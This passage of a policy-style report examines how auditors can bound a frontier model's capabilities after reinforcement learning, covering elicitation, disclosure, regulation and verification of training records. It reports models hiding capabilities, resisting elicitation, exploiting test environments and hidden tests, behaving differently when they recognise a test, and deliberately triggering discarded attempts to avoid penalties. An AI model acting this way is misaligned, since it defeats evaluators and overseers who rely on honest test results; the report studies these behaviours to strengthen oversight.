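| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Greenblatt and colleagues | partial |
| RL with an answer checker and no demonstrations | Greenblatt and colleagues | most of it for code, much less for competition mathematics |
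| Editing activations | Le and colleagues | 94 to 101% on eleven models |

The auditors did badly even though fine-tuning worked, because recovering an ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it. Fine-tuning on a single example also raised one harmless model's score by 10 points on a set of science questions. The auditors ran out of time to train the models on the security tasks where the second model underperformed. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training had done more than remove the lock. This matters less for bounding a model's capability than for detecting concealment, because an auditor setting a bound needs to know the level the model can reach, not why it scored lower before.

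Fine-tuning depends on good demonstrations, which may not exist for tasks that people can't do well. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. Taylor and colleagues add that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's answers may disrupt its reasoning, so the score after fine-tuning could be lower than the model's best. RL needs no demonstrations, but it did poorly on competition mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any of the problems, which left few successes to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) also showed that models can learn to resist RL-based elicitation.

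Models that researchers lock on purpose may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. If an elicitation method fails on purposely locked models, an auditor has reason to reject it, but success doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a commercial model.

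### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking can inflate test scores as well as reward curves. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main figure is a 50% time horizon, based on tasks that the model completes half the time, whereas AISI used an 80% success rate.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

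| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating attempts. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out. If the model cheats all ten times, the first two figures become 0% and 100%, and there are no attempts left from which to calculate the third. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval runs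 up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but an auditor can still draw some conclusions from them. If METR detected nearly all the cheating, the model can succeed by permitted means about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person several hours. Cheating that METR missed would make even this estimate too high. The 11.3 hours isn't an upper limit, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. The 270 hours figure shows only that the model could pass the tests for weeks-long tasks in an environment with exploitable weaknesses, not that it can do weeks of useful work, and METR regards its tasks as unreliable at that length anyway.

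Testers would have to repair the environment and repeat the attempts to narrow the range. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This estimate is reasonable but weaker than a capability bound from a test, because a trend can't rule out an unusually large jump and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

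### When models recognise a test

An auditor who uses a test to predict how a model will perform in real use has to assume that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes that assumption less reliable. A model that recognises a test might hold back and score too low, or exploit the test and score too high. It might also behave better than it would with real users.

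In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. The study doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

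This measurement also has an elicitation gap. Using the same questions for every model, instead of the best ones for each, lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08.

Testers can't rely on models to mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two successive Anthropic models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
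|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An auditor who only searched the attempts for such remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen, although it had more than tripled by the other measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports very few such remarks in its own tests, and states that models probably sometimes recognise a test without revealing it in their reasoning.

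Training after pretraining can increase a model's awareness that it is being tested, so the pretraining loss record does not show the increase. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found a large increase after RL aimed only at improving capabilities.

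It is less clear whether awareness changes what models do. The same review cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that stated awareness had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. A refusal in a test could therefore hide an ability that the model would show in real use. Other work in the review found that models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. This suggests that awareness is a bigger problem for claims about how a model will behave than about what it can do, although a test of a dangerous ability can look like both a safety test and a capability test.

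Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. Without that access, an evaluator may be unable to reach a conclusion. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

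METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment too, but was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was fairly easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional testing before release can't settle whether a model has done so, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

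## What do developers record and disclose about these stages today?

Most outside auditors have to work from the developer's own documents. A few research groups publish enough for an auditor to follow a model through every stage of training. Commercial developers often describe their RL methods in detail but leave out the total compute, or give a total that excludes some of the training behind the model. Rules in the EU and California call for more information about testing than about RL, and the fuller EU documents go to regulators, not to the public.

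### Open technical reports

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually complete records. Its *Olmo 3* release (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table compares this release with reports from three companies.

| Model | What the developer publishes about post-training | Compute figure | What the figure leaves out |
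|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (32B) | data, code, logs and checkpoints | about 47 days of pretraining, 9 of post-training | later RL for Olmo 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | description of the stages | 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training | RL of the model it learned from |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | description of the stages | RL budget over 10% of pretraining cost | the exact amount |
| Composer 2 | reward curves, types of task | no RL total in the main text | all RL compute |
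| MAI-Thinking-1 | reward curves, settings, numbers of problems | 4,864 chips in the largest RL job | how long the job ran |

Checkpoints let an auditor run tests on a half-trained model, including tests the developer never thought of. The Olmo team also reports separate scores after SFT, after preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and after RL, so readers can see what each stage added.

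The published pretraining data help show whether a gain from RL is real. If a benchmark's questions were already in those data, RL may only prompt the model to recall the answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards improved scores on such a benchmark as much as correct ones did. Most RL research starts from models whose pretraining data are secret, so outsiders can't rule out this explanation.

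Developers also differ in what data they use to train what they call a base model. The Olmo team deliberately included reasoning traces in midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. Microsoft AI excluded them, so MAI-Thinking-1 began RL without having trained on any. The two developers' gains from RL therefore start from different points.

Even the Olmo records have gaps. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which analysed the checkpoints, found that nobody had documented the training step of the final model in one RL series, and could establish only that it came after step 1,900. That isn't enough to place the model on a reward curve. The nine days of post-training are also hard to interpret. They include repeated runs with different settings, so they overstate the length of the final run, but they exclude the extended RL that produced the flagship Olmo 3.1 Think.

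DeepSeek's GPU-hour figures for V3 can mislead even though they are correct. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context window and 5,000 for post-training, which is under 0.2% of the total. But part of post-training consisted of distilling reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't include the RL used to train those models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the RL for R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 29 times V3's post-training figure. V3 learned from an early R1 model, whose RL may have taken fewer hours, but a reader who saw only V3's GPU-hour figures would not know about that RL.

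The same problem can arise within a single project when specialist models teach the final one, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model, Kimi K2.5, and breaks the RL tasks down by type. It includes curves showing that the average score and the best score of several attempts both rose during RL. Some of the tasks used for these curves come from Cursor's private benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

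Microsoft AI gives more detail about its training tasks. Its team started with 102 million proposed changes to public code and ended with 265,617 working software problems from 94,044 repositories. The team also collected more than 5 million science and mathematics problems and generated 130,000 tasks that require tools.

These descriptions help an auditor judge which scores could still rise, something the scores alone do not show. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but Microsoft AI had not trained it on tasks of that kind. The score therefore reflects skills carried over from other training, and training on terminal tasks might raise it considerably.

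### Test budgets and scaffolds

A published score is easier to interpret when the developer states the test conditions. Microsoft AI averaged four runs per benchmark and allowed a context of 256,000 tokens on coding tasks and up to 256,000 output tokens on the science, mathematics and competitive programming tests. On coding tasks, the model worked in a simple loop with one or two tools, and the team ignored Terminal-Bench's time limits. An auditor can tell from these details that the team did not use an elaborate scaffold, so better elicitation might raise the scores.

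Cursor gives two scores for many competing models, one from its own harness and one from the model's developer. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 66.5% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness and 75.1% in OpenAI's own results. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks, which Cursor counted as failures.

The choice of harness even changes how much Cursor's training appears to have achieved. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, which implies a gain of 8.6 points with the harness held fixed. Moonshot, Kimi K2.5's developer, reported 73.0%, which implies a gain of less than one point. Moonshot's score may be closer to what Kimi K2.5 could already do in a harness that suited it. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is more than 10 points whichever Kimi K2.5 score is used.

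Some developers acknowledge that their own scores are too low. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that a penalty on long answers lowered the published results, and that performance improved when the team removed it. In one evaluation, at least a fifth of the test cases also needed more context than the 128,000 tokens the model supports.

Outside testers supply some of this information for closed models. ARC Prize and Epoch AI both published the conditions and costs of their tests of GPT-6 Astra, but neither could report how much RL was used to train the model.

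### Requirements in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that normally covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Developers who sign it fill in a Model Documentation Form, which covers the main stages of training, the methods, the important design choices and the total training compute. They give the form to the EU's AI Office on request and don't have to publish it.

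A developer could describe its RL on this form in a few sentences, but there is no field for a reward curve or for RL's share of the compute.

The Code requires much more information about testing. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that explains how it tested the model and elicited its abilities. The elicitation must match the state of the art and account for what people misusing the model could realistically do, which may mean adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) also notes that the Code requires developers to account for inference compute.

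California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and RL towards that total. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify what a summary must include about token budgets, scaffolds or the checkpoint tested, so the public summaries may contain little detail. The European document is more detailed but stays with the regulator.

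### The dispute over training compute thresholds

Both laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Ord argues that inference compute weakens this approach. He cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI that multiplying inference compute by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3 to 10. If that rate held for four tenfold increases, 10,000 times the inference compute would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times the pretraining compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses this much extra inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. That would be too expensive for everyday use, but someone could pay for it on a few important tasks.

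Ord is also concerned about inference during training. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process. This compute counts towards the EU threshold, but the Act's oversight begins only when the developer puts the model on the European market. Ord warns that until then, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside it knowing.

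*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies three gaps in current rules. He illustrates the first with DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold.

| Gap | Proposed reform | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model below the threshold can match a frontier model by reasoning longer | declare the largest reasoning budget available per call | signed technical specifications and usage logs |
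| Tests with a fixed budget miss what a larger budget allows | test dangerous capabilities at the largest budget offered | a benchmark run at several budgets |
| Auditors can't see hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not show what determined the answer | keep full reasoning traces for high-risk uses | disclose training that makes the traces less reliable |

The reform for fixed-budget tests is the strongest because it addresses an error that AISI has measured. The EU Code already partly covers it. Declaring a budget per call is less useful because users can make many calls, and Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that one task for an AI agent can involve hundreds. He also accepts that the developer of an open-weight model can't control how people run it, and that his reforms don't cover distillation.

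Regulators could not close these gaps by adding inference to the compute total. Under the usual approximation, running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before RL, so it would have to process about 100 trillion tokens at inference to match that compute. A single attempt at a task with 50 million tokens uses about one two-millionth of this amount and would barely change the total, even though AISI found that budgets of this size can greatly improve results on cyber tasks.

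The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23, and require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests whether inference would make such limits ineffective. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper as a fellow on the team's programme, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

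He compared published scores on four benchmarks with the number of tokens each model used. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and scores levelled off beyond a certain token budget in every period he examined. That budget generally grew over time. He concludes that the best performance still needs a lot of training compute, so the thresholds remain useful, although regulators should allow for gains from inference when they set them.

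His estimate of the exchange rate between training and inference compute is consistent with Ord's. He finds that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to reach the same score. The token counts he gives for a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, are 1.6 million for the smaller model and 111,300 for the larger one, a factor of only 14. At these rates, 10,000 times the inference would replace roughly 700 to 2,800 times the training compute, close to the factor of 1,000 in Ord's example. Both rates are based on token counts, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the larger model used three times as much compute per token, generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take less than five times the compute.

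The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far the trade can continue before scores level off. Ruiloba Portilla has limited evidence on this. His curves combine the best scores of different models at each budget, so they don't show what happens when one model gets more tokens. He also leaves out repeated attempts, and his benchmarks mostly cover science and mathematics. Scores on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, by contrast, did not level off at the budgets it tried.

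Ord also wants to keep thresholds, since models trained with a lot of compute benefit from extra inference too. He suggests a lower threshold for models post-trained for long reasoning, or rules based on tested capabilities. The AI Act already lets the AI Office designate a model because of its capabilities, but SB 53 grants no such power. Both authors treat training compute as a way to choose which models to examine, but neither gives an auditor a way to calculate what a chosen model can do.

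Incomplete disclosure can make it unclear whether a model reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Based on the parameters and tokens that Microsoft AI reports, training before RL took about 7 × 10^24 operations, so another 3 × 10^24 would bring the total to the threshold. The largest RL job used 4,864 chips. If each averaged 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second, the job would need to run for about four weeks to make up the difference. The report doesn't give the job's length, so readers can't tell whether the finished model reaches the threshold.

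### Secrecy and confidential access

SB 53 lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers have a strong case for keeping RL recipes secret, because small details can be valuable and easy to copy, like the change in numerical precision that raised the ceiling in Khatri's experiments. Published reasoning traces would also give competitors material for distillation. Security is a better reason for withholding methods than for withholding results. A full account of how testers got a model to write working exploits could help an attacker, but disclosing the token budget and success rate would reveal much less.

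Developers also have a scientific reason to keep test questions private, since published questions can end up in training data. Cursor built its benchmark from its own engineers' work partly for this reason. It cites OpenAI, which stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

Confidential access can address many of these concerns. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could read the reward curves, inspect the training tasks and test checkpoints without revealing the developer's training methods to competitors. A developer can also give auditors versions it is unlikely to release, such as the less restricted GPT-5.6 Sol that METR received. But readers then have to trust the auditor's account, which the developer may have had to approve, as OpenAI did with METR's.

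An auditor may also need access to more than one company. Cursor could open all its files on Composer 2, but Moonshot would still hold the records of the RL already done on Kimi K2.5.

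## Which further records would let an auditor bound final capability, and how could they be checked?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 a year since then. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. If so, an auditor with only this record would have missed most of that progress.

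The comparison may be somewhat unfair to pretraining. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer tokens leaves more to predict in each one, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Microsoft suggests comparing developers by bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token) / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

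A model with a loss of 0.80 nats per token and four bytes per token scores 0.289 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 0.66 nats per token and three bytes per token scores 0.317, which is worse despite its lower loss per token.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should adopt this kind of loss measurement as a shared metric. He also wants them to agree on limits based on this and other measures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A limit on loss alone would restrict only the base model. It would not have prevented the gains between SWE-2 and SWE-2.1, where Cognition more than doubled some scores without new pretraining.

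To bound the finished model's capability, an auditor needs records of the stages after pretraining. Some of these records already appear in published proposals. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines on what a developer should document before continuing a frontier RL run. The need for the other records is inferred from research on RL and inference compute.

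| Record | What an auditor can infer | What remains unknown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage and distilled data | which other models' training contributed | teachers the developer leaves out | partly proposed by OpenAI |
| RL compute by stage | how far a forecast has to reach | the size of the gain | inference |
| Environments and graders | which skills are likely to improve | skills that improve indirectly | OpenAI proposes reviewing them; disclosure is an inference |
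| Reward curve, entropy, response length | whether and why a run has stalled | what another recipe could reach | inference |
| Regular checkpoints | how any testable skill developed | changes between checkpoints | inference; OpenAI has agreed to give METR some |
| pass@k at large k | rare successes that RL could make common | tasks with no successes | inference |
| Score against budget | what more tokens add | results beyond the largest budget | proposed by McFadyen and colleagues and Caparelli Piochi |
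| Scaffold versions | whether weights or software caused a change | scaffolds built by others | inference |
| Elicitation log | whether testers were still finding gains | methods nobody tried | METR's and AISI's protocols |

### Records of training

A lineage record would list every model whose weights, answers or judgements went into the finished one. Cursor says it built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, so an auditor of one should look at test results for the other. OpenAI's guidelines cover part of this record. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI asks developers to make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers. The aim is to undo the effects of bad output, but an auditor could use the same information to trace an ability back to a teacher model.

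The record should give each teacher's full RL compute. If a teacher trained with 100,000 GPU-hours of RL were used to train ten student models, dividing the total would assign 10,000 to each student, although any one of them might have gained most of the teacher's capability. Even a complete list of the models deliberately used as teachers would not cover AI-written text that entered the training data through ordinary web pages.

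For each stage, the auditor needs the GPU-hours of RL and the number of attempts and tokens. These figures show how far the planned training extends beyond the range where anyone has tested a forecast. An auditor shouldn't assume that RL will take the same share of compute as it did for the developer's previous model. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with a 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget for pretraining and RL grew.

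A record of environments should describe the types of task, the graders and the rules for discarding attempts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, shows why these rules matter. Cursor originally discarded any attempt in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it then avoided a negative reward.

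Leaving discarded attempts out of the pass rate could make a reward curve rise even if the model has not improved. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts. If it learns to get 30 of its failures discarded, its measured pass rate rises to 50 out of 70, or 71%. An auditor who knows the rule for discarding attempts and the number discarded can correct the figure.

The auditor can also check the graders by examining a random sample of accepted solutions. If 30 of 100 are wrong, the share of all accepted solutions that are wrong is probably between about 21% and 40%. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI agents and human reviewers to find flawed environments, though the guidelines are meant to avoid rewarding bad behaviour.

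Reward curves are easier to interpret alongside entropy and response length. When the score on held-out problems stops rising, the responses may have reached the output limit, and raising that limit could let the score improve again. If entropy has fallen almost to zero, GRPO may have little left to learn from. A plateau without either sign is better evidence that the recipe is near the highest score it can reach.

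### Records of testing

Saved checkpoints are probably the most useful of these records, because an auditor can test them on skills the developer never measured. RL gains often grow with the logarithm of compute, so an auditor can estimate the trend better from checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours than from four checkpoints in the last 1,000 hours.

For repeated attempts, the auditor should ask for the number of successes on each task. If a model makes n attempts at a task and succeeds c times, the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts includes a success is

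pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For two successes in 1,000 attempts, pass@100 is 19%. An average over hundreds of tasks would hide this one, yet further RL might make its rare success routine. A task with no successes could still become solvable later, as the BoxNet result showed.

The auditor also needs scores for more than one checkpoint, each tested at several token budgets, because RL can change how much a model's score improves with extra tokens. For failed attempts, the record should show whether the model ran out of tokens, stopped on its own or hit a software error.

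A scaffold record should preserve the code, prompts, tools and settings of each version, so that an auditor can run old weights with the new scaffold and new weights with the old one. If a new release scores 15 points higher than the last, but the old weights gain 12 points from the new scaffold alone, most of the improvement came from software that might also work with other models. The record should also include the training harness. Cursor trains Composer in the harness its product uses, so testing Composer in an unfamiliar one might understate what it can do.

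An elicitation log shows how hard the testers tried and whether they stopped too early. Suppose two teams both finish with a score of 52%. The first team's best scores at the end of each week were 40%, 47%, 51% and 52%, so it was running out of improvements. The second team's were 40%, 44%, 48% and 52%. It was still gaining four points a week, so the auditor should allow a larger margin for that team. The log must include failed changes as well as successful ones.

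### A hypothetical audit

The figures in this audit are invented. A developer has given a model 10,000 GPU-hours of RL and wants to continue to 20,000. The auditor has to judge whether the finished model could solve more than 75% of 200 private hacking tasks, with one attempt of up to 50 million tokens per task. The developer hands over checkpoints from the whole run. The auditor tests them several times on every task, at two budgets, and gets these results for two of them:

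| RL so far | 5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPU-hours | 26% | 34% |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 30% | 50% |

The simplest approach starts from the demonstrated score of 30% and adds three separate gains. At the smaller budget, a log-linear fit predicts 4 more points from doubling the RL compute, and the steepest curve that still fits the checkpoints predicts 10, which is the figure the auditor uses. Raising the budget adds 20 points to the current checkpoint's score. On similar models, another month of work on prompts and scaffolds added as many as 10 points at the smaller budget. The total is 70%, which is below the level of concern.

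But the auditor can also measure some of these effects together. At the larger budget, the log-linear fit predicts a gain of 16 points from the extra RL, and the steepest plausible curve predicts 22. The margin for better elicitation is smaller at this budget, because the extra tokens already let the model solve some of the tasks that it would otherwise have needed a better scaffold to solve.

| Component | Separate gains | Measured at the larger budget |
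|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated score | 30% | 50% |
| Further RL, highest plausible forecast | +10 points | +22 points |
| Larger budget | +20 points | included above |
| Better elicitation | +10 points | +5 points |
| Upper estimate | 70% | 77% |

Adding the separate gains overestimated the effect of elicitation by 5 points and underestimated the effect of RL by 12 points. Gains overlap when two changes solve the same tasks, and they can reinforce each other when a task needs both changes. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of finding a flaw in a program and a 20% chance of turning that flaw into a working exploit, so it succeeds 4% of the time. If RL raises only the first chance to 80%, or a larger budget raises only the second to 80%, the model succeeds 16% of the time. Adding these two 12-point gains to the original 4% gives 28%, but the two changes together raise the success rate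 to 64%.

The upper estimate is 77%, so the auditor can't support a bound of 75% for the whole planned run, but a shorter extension might be acceptable. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 GPU-hours is 0.585 of a doubling, so the log-linear fit predicts 9.4 more points. Adding the same 6 points for uncertainty in the fit and 5 for elicitation gives an upper estimate of 70.4%.

The auditor could then conclude that the model will solve at most 71% of tasks like these under the following conditions:

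- The weights come from this run, with the current recipe and environments and no more than 15,000 GPU-hours of RL.
- The user makes one attempt per task, with up to 50 million tokens.
- The model has a command line and a debugger but no internet access, and the scaffold is no better than a month's further work could make it.
- Nobody fine-tunes the model further.
- The bound rests on elicitation methods known on 1 December 2026, and lapses when the developer reaches 15,000 GPU-hours or after three months, whichever comes first.

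This bound is a justified estimate, but it would fail if the model improved suddenly between 10,000 and 15,000 hours, or if the model gained more from better elicitation than the similar models did. At 15,000 hours, the auditor can replace the forecast with a measurement. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who makes ten attempts per task, which the auditor would have to test separately.

### Checking training records

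A developer could omit an RL run from these records or replace one checkpoint with another. Cryptographic hashes make later changes detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. During training, the developer can send an outside party a chain of hashes:

h_t = H(h_(t-1), checkpoint_t, log_t)

Here H is the hash function, and each new code depends on the previous code, the new checkpoint and the new log. The developer keeps the weights secret. If an auditor later receives the files, recomputing the chain will show whether anyone has changed them, but it won't reveal a score that was already false when the developer hashed it.

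An auditor can catch false scores by retesting randomly chosen checkpoints. If a share f of the scores are false, the chance of finding at least one by retesting m checkpoints is about 1 - (1 - f)^m. With 20 checkpoints, the auditor has an 88% chance of finding a false score if 10% are false, but only an 18% chance if 1% are. The developer must not know in advance which checkpoints the auditor will choose.

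An auditor can check the training itself by loading one checkpoint, repeating the next stretch of training and comparing the result with the following checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops this kind of check. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, which limits its freedom to choose a convenient order for the data afterwards. The paper also uses models' tendency to overfit temporarily to recent training data, so an unusually low loss on particular examples is evidence that the model trained on them at that point.

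Neither check would reveal a training run that the developer didn't declare. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors could then ask the developer to show which declared run produced each snapshot. His plan also includes monitoring the chip supply chain, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

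Ordinary hardware logs would help an auditor find compute that is missing from a developer's other records. For example, 5,000 GPUs running for 30 days provide 3.6 million GPU-hours. If the developer's training, testing and customer records account for 2.9 million, 700,000 are unexplained. Those hours may be idle time or failed jobs, but they are also enough for seven RL stages the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

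### Why RL is harder to replay

Re-running a segment of training works best when the data are fixed in advance. In RL, the model generates its own training data, and small numerical differences between chips can change which token it generates. If a replay has a 0.01% chance of producing a different token at each position, a 10,000-token attempt will differ somewhere 63% of the time. Everything after that point may differ too, including whether the attempt succeeds.

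Many developers also run RL asynchronously, with some chips generating attempts while others update the weights. A single training batch can then contain attempts from several versions of the model, and its contents depend on which attempts finish first. An auditor who starts from the same checkpoint and random seed would probably get a different batch, even if the developer's records were accurate.

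The auditor can avoid this problem by checking the generation of attempts separately from the weight updates. To make the updates checkable, the developer must save every attempt, its reward, its place in the batch and the version of the weights that produced it. The auditor feeds the saved attempts back into the training software and checks that the new weights are close to the recorded ones. The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding errors, which the auditor should set by repeating an honestly recorded training segment several times.

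To check the saved attempts, the auditor can calculate the probability p of each token under the checkpoint that supposedly wrote it, which takes much less time than generating the text again. If the checkpoint did write the text, the average of -ln(p) should be close to the checkpoint's average entropy at those positions, after allowing for the sampling settings. If the entropy is 0.3 nats per token but the average of -ln(p) is 0.5, the excess over 10,000 tokens is 2,000 nats. That is far too much for chance, so another model probably wrote the text. An auditor could use this check to detect distillation recorded as ordinary RL.

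Later work has addressed both difficulties, at a smaller scale than commercial training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes recording how the original run rounded its calculations so that a different type of chip can reproduce the training exactly. The method was tested on small models. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes asynchronous RL on a 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts generated on computers that the organisers didn't control. The organisers checked these attempts with TOPLOC, which stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations and tolerates small differences between chips.

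A developer could still mislead an auditor under these methods. It could generate 100 genuine attempts and save only the 16 that suit its account, and each of the 16 would pass the probability test. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to each attempt before grading it, and the auditor would have to compare the number of attempts with the hardware logs.

Training on customers' interactions complicates even that comparison. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor turns billions of tokens from ordinary use of Composer into training data. The compute that produced those tokens would appear in the logs as serving customers, not as RL. An auditor who counted only the training jobs would miss the compute used to generate the attempts, which is often the largest part of RL compute.

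### Safety cases and outside evaluators

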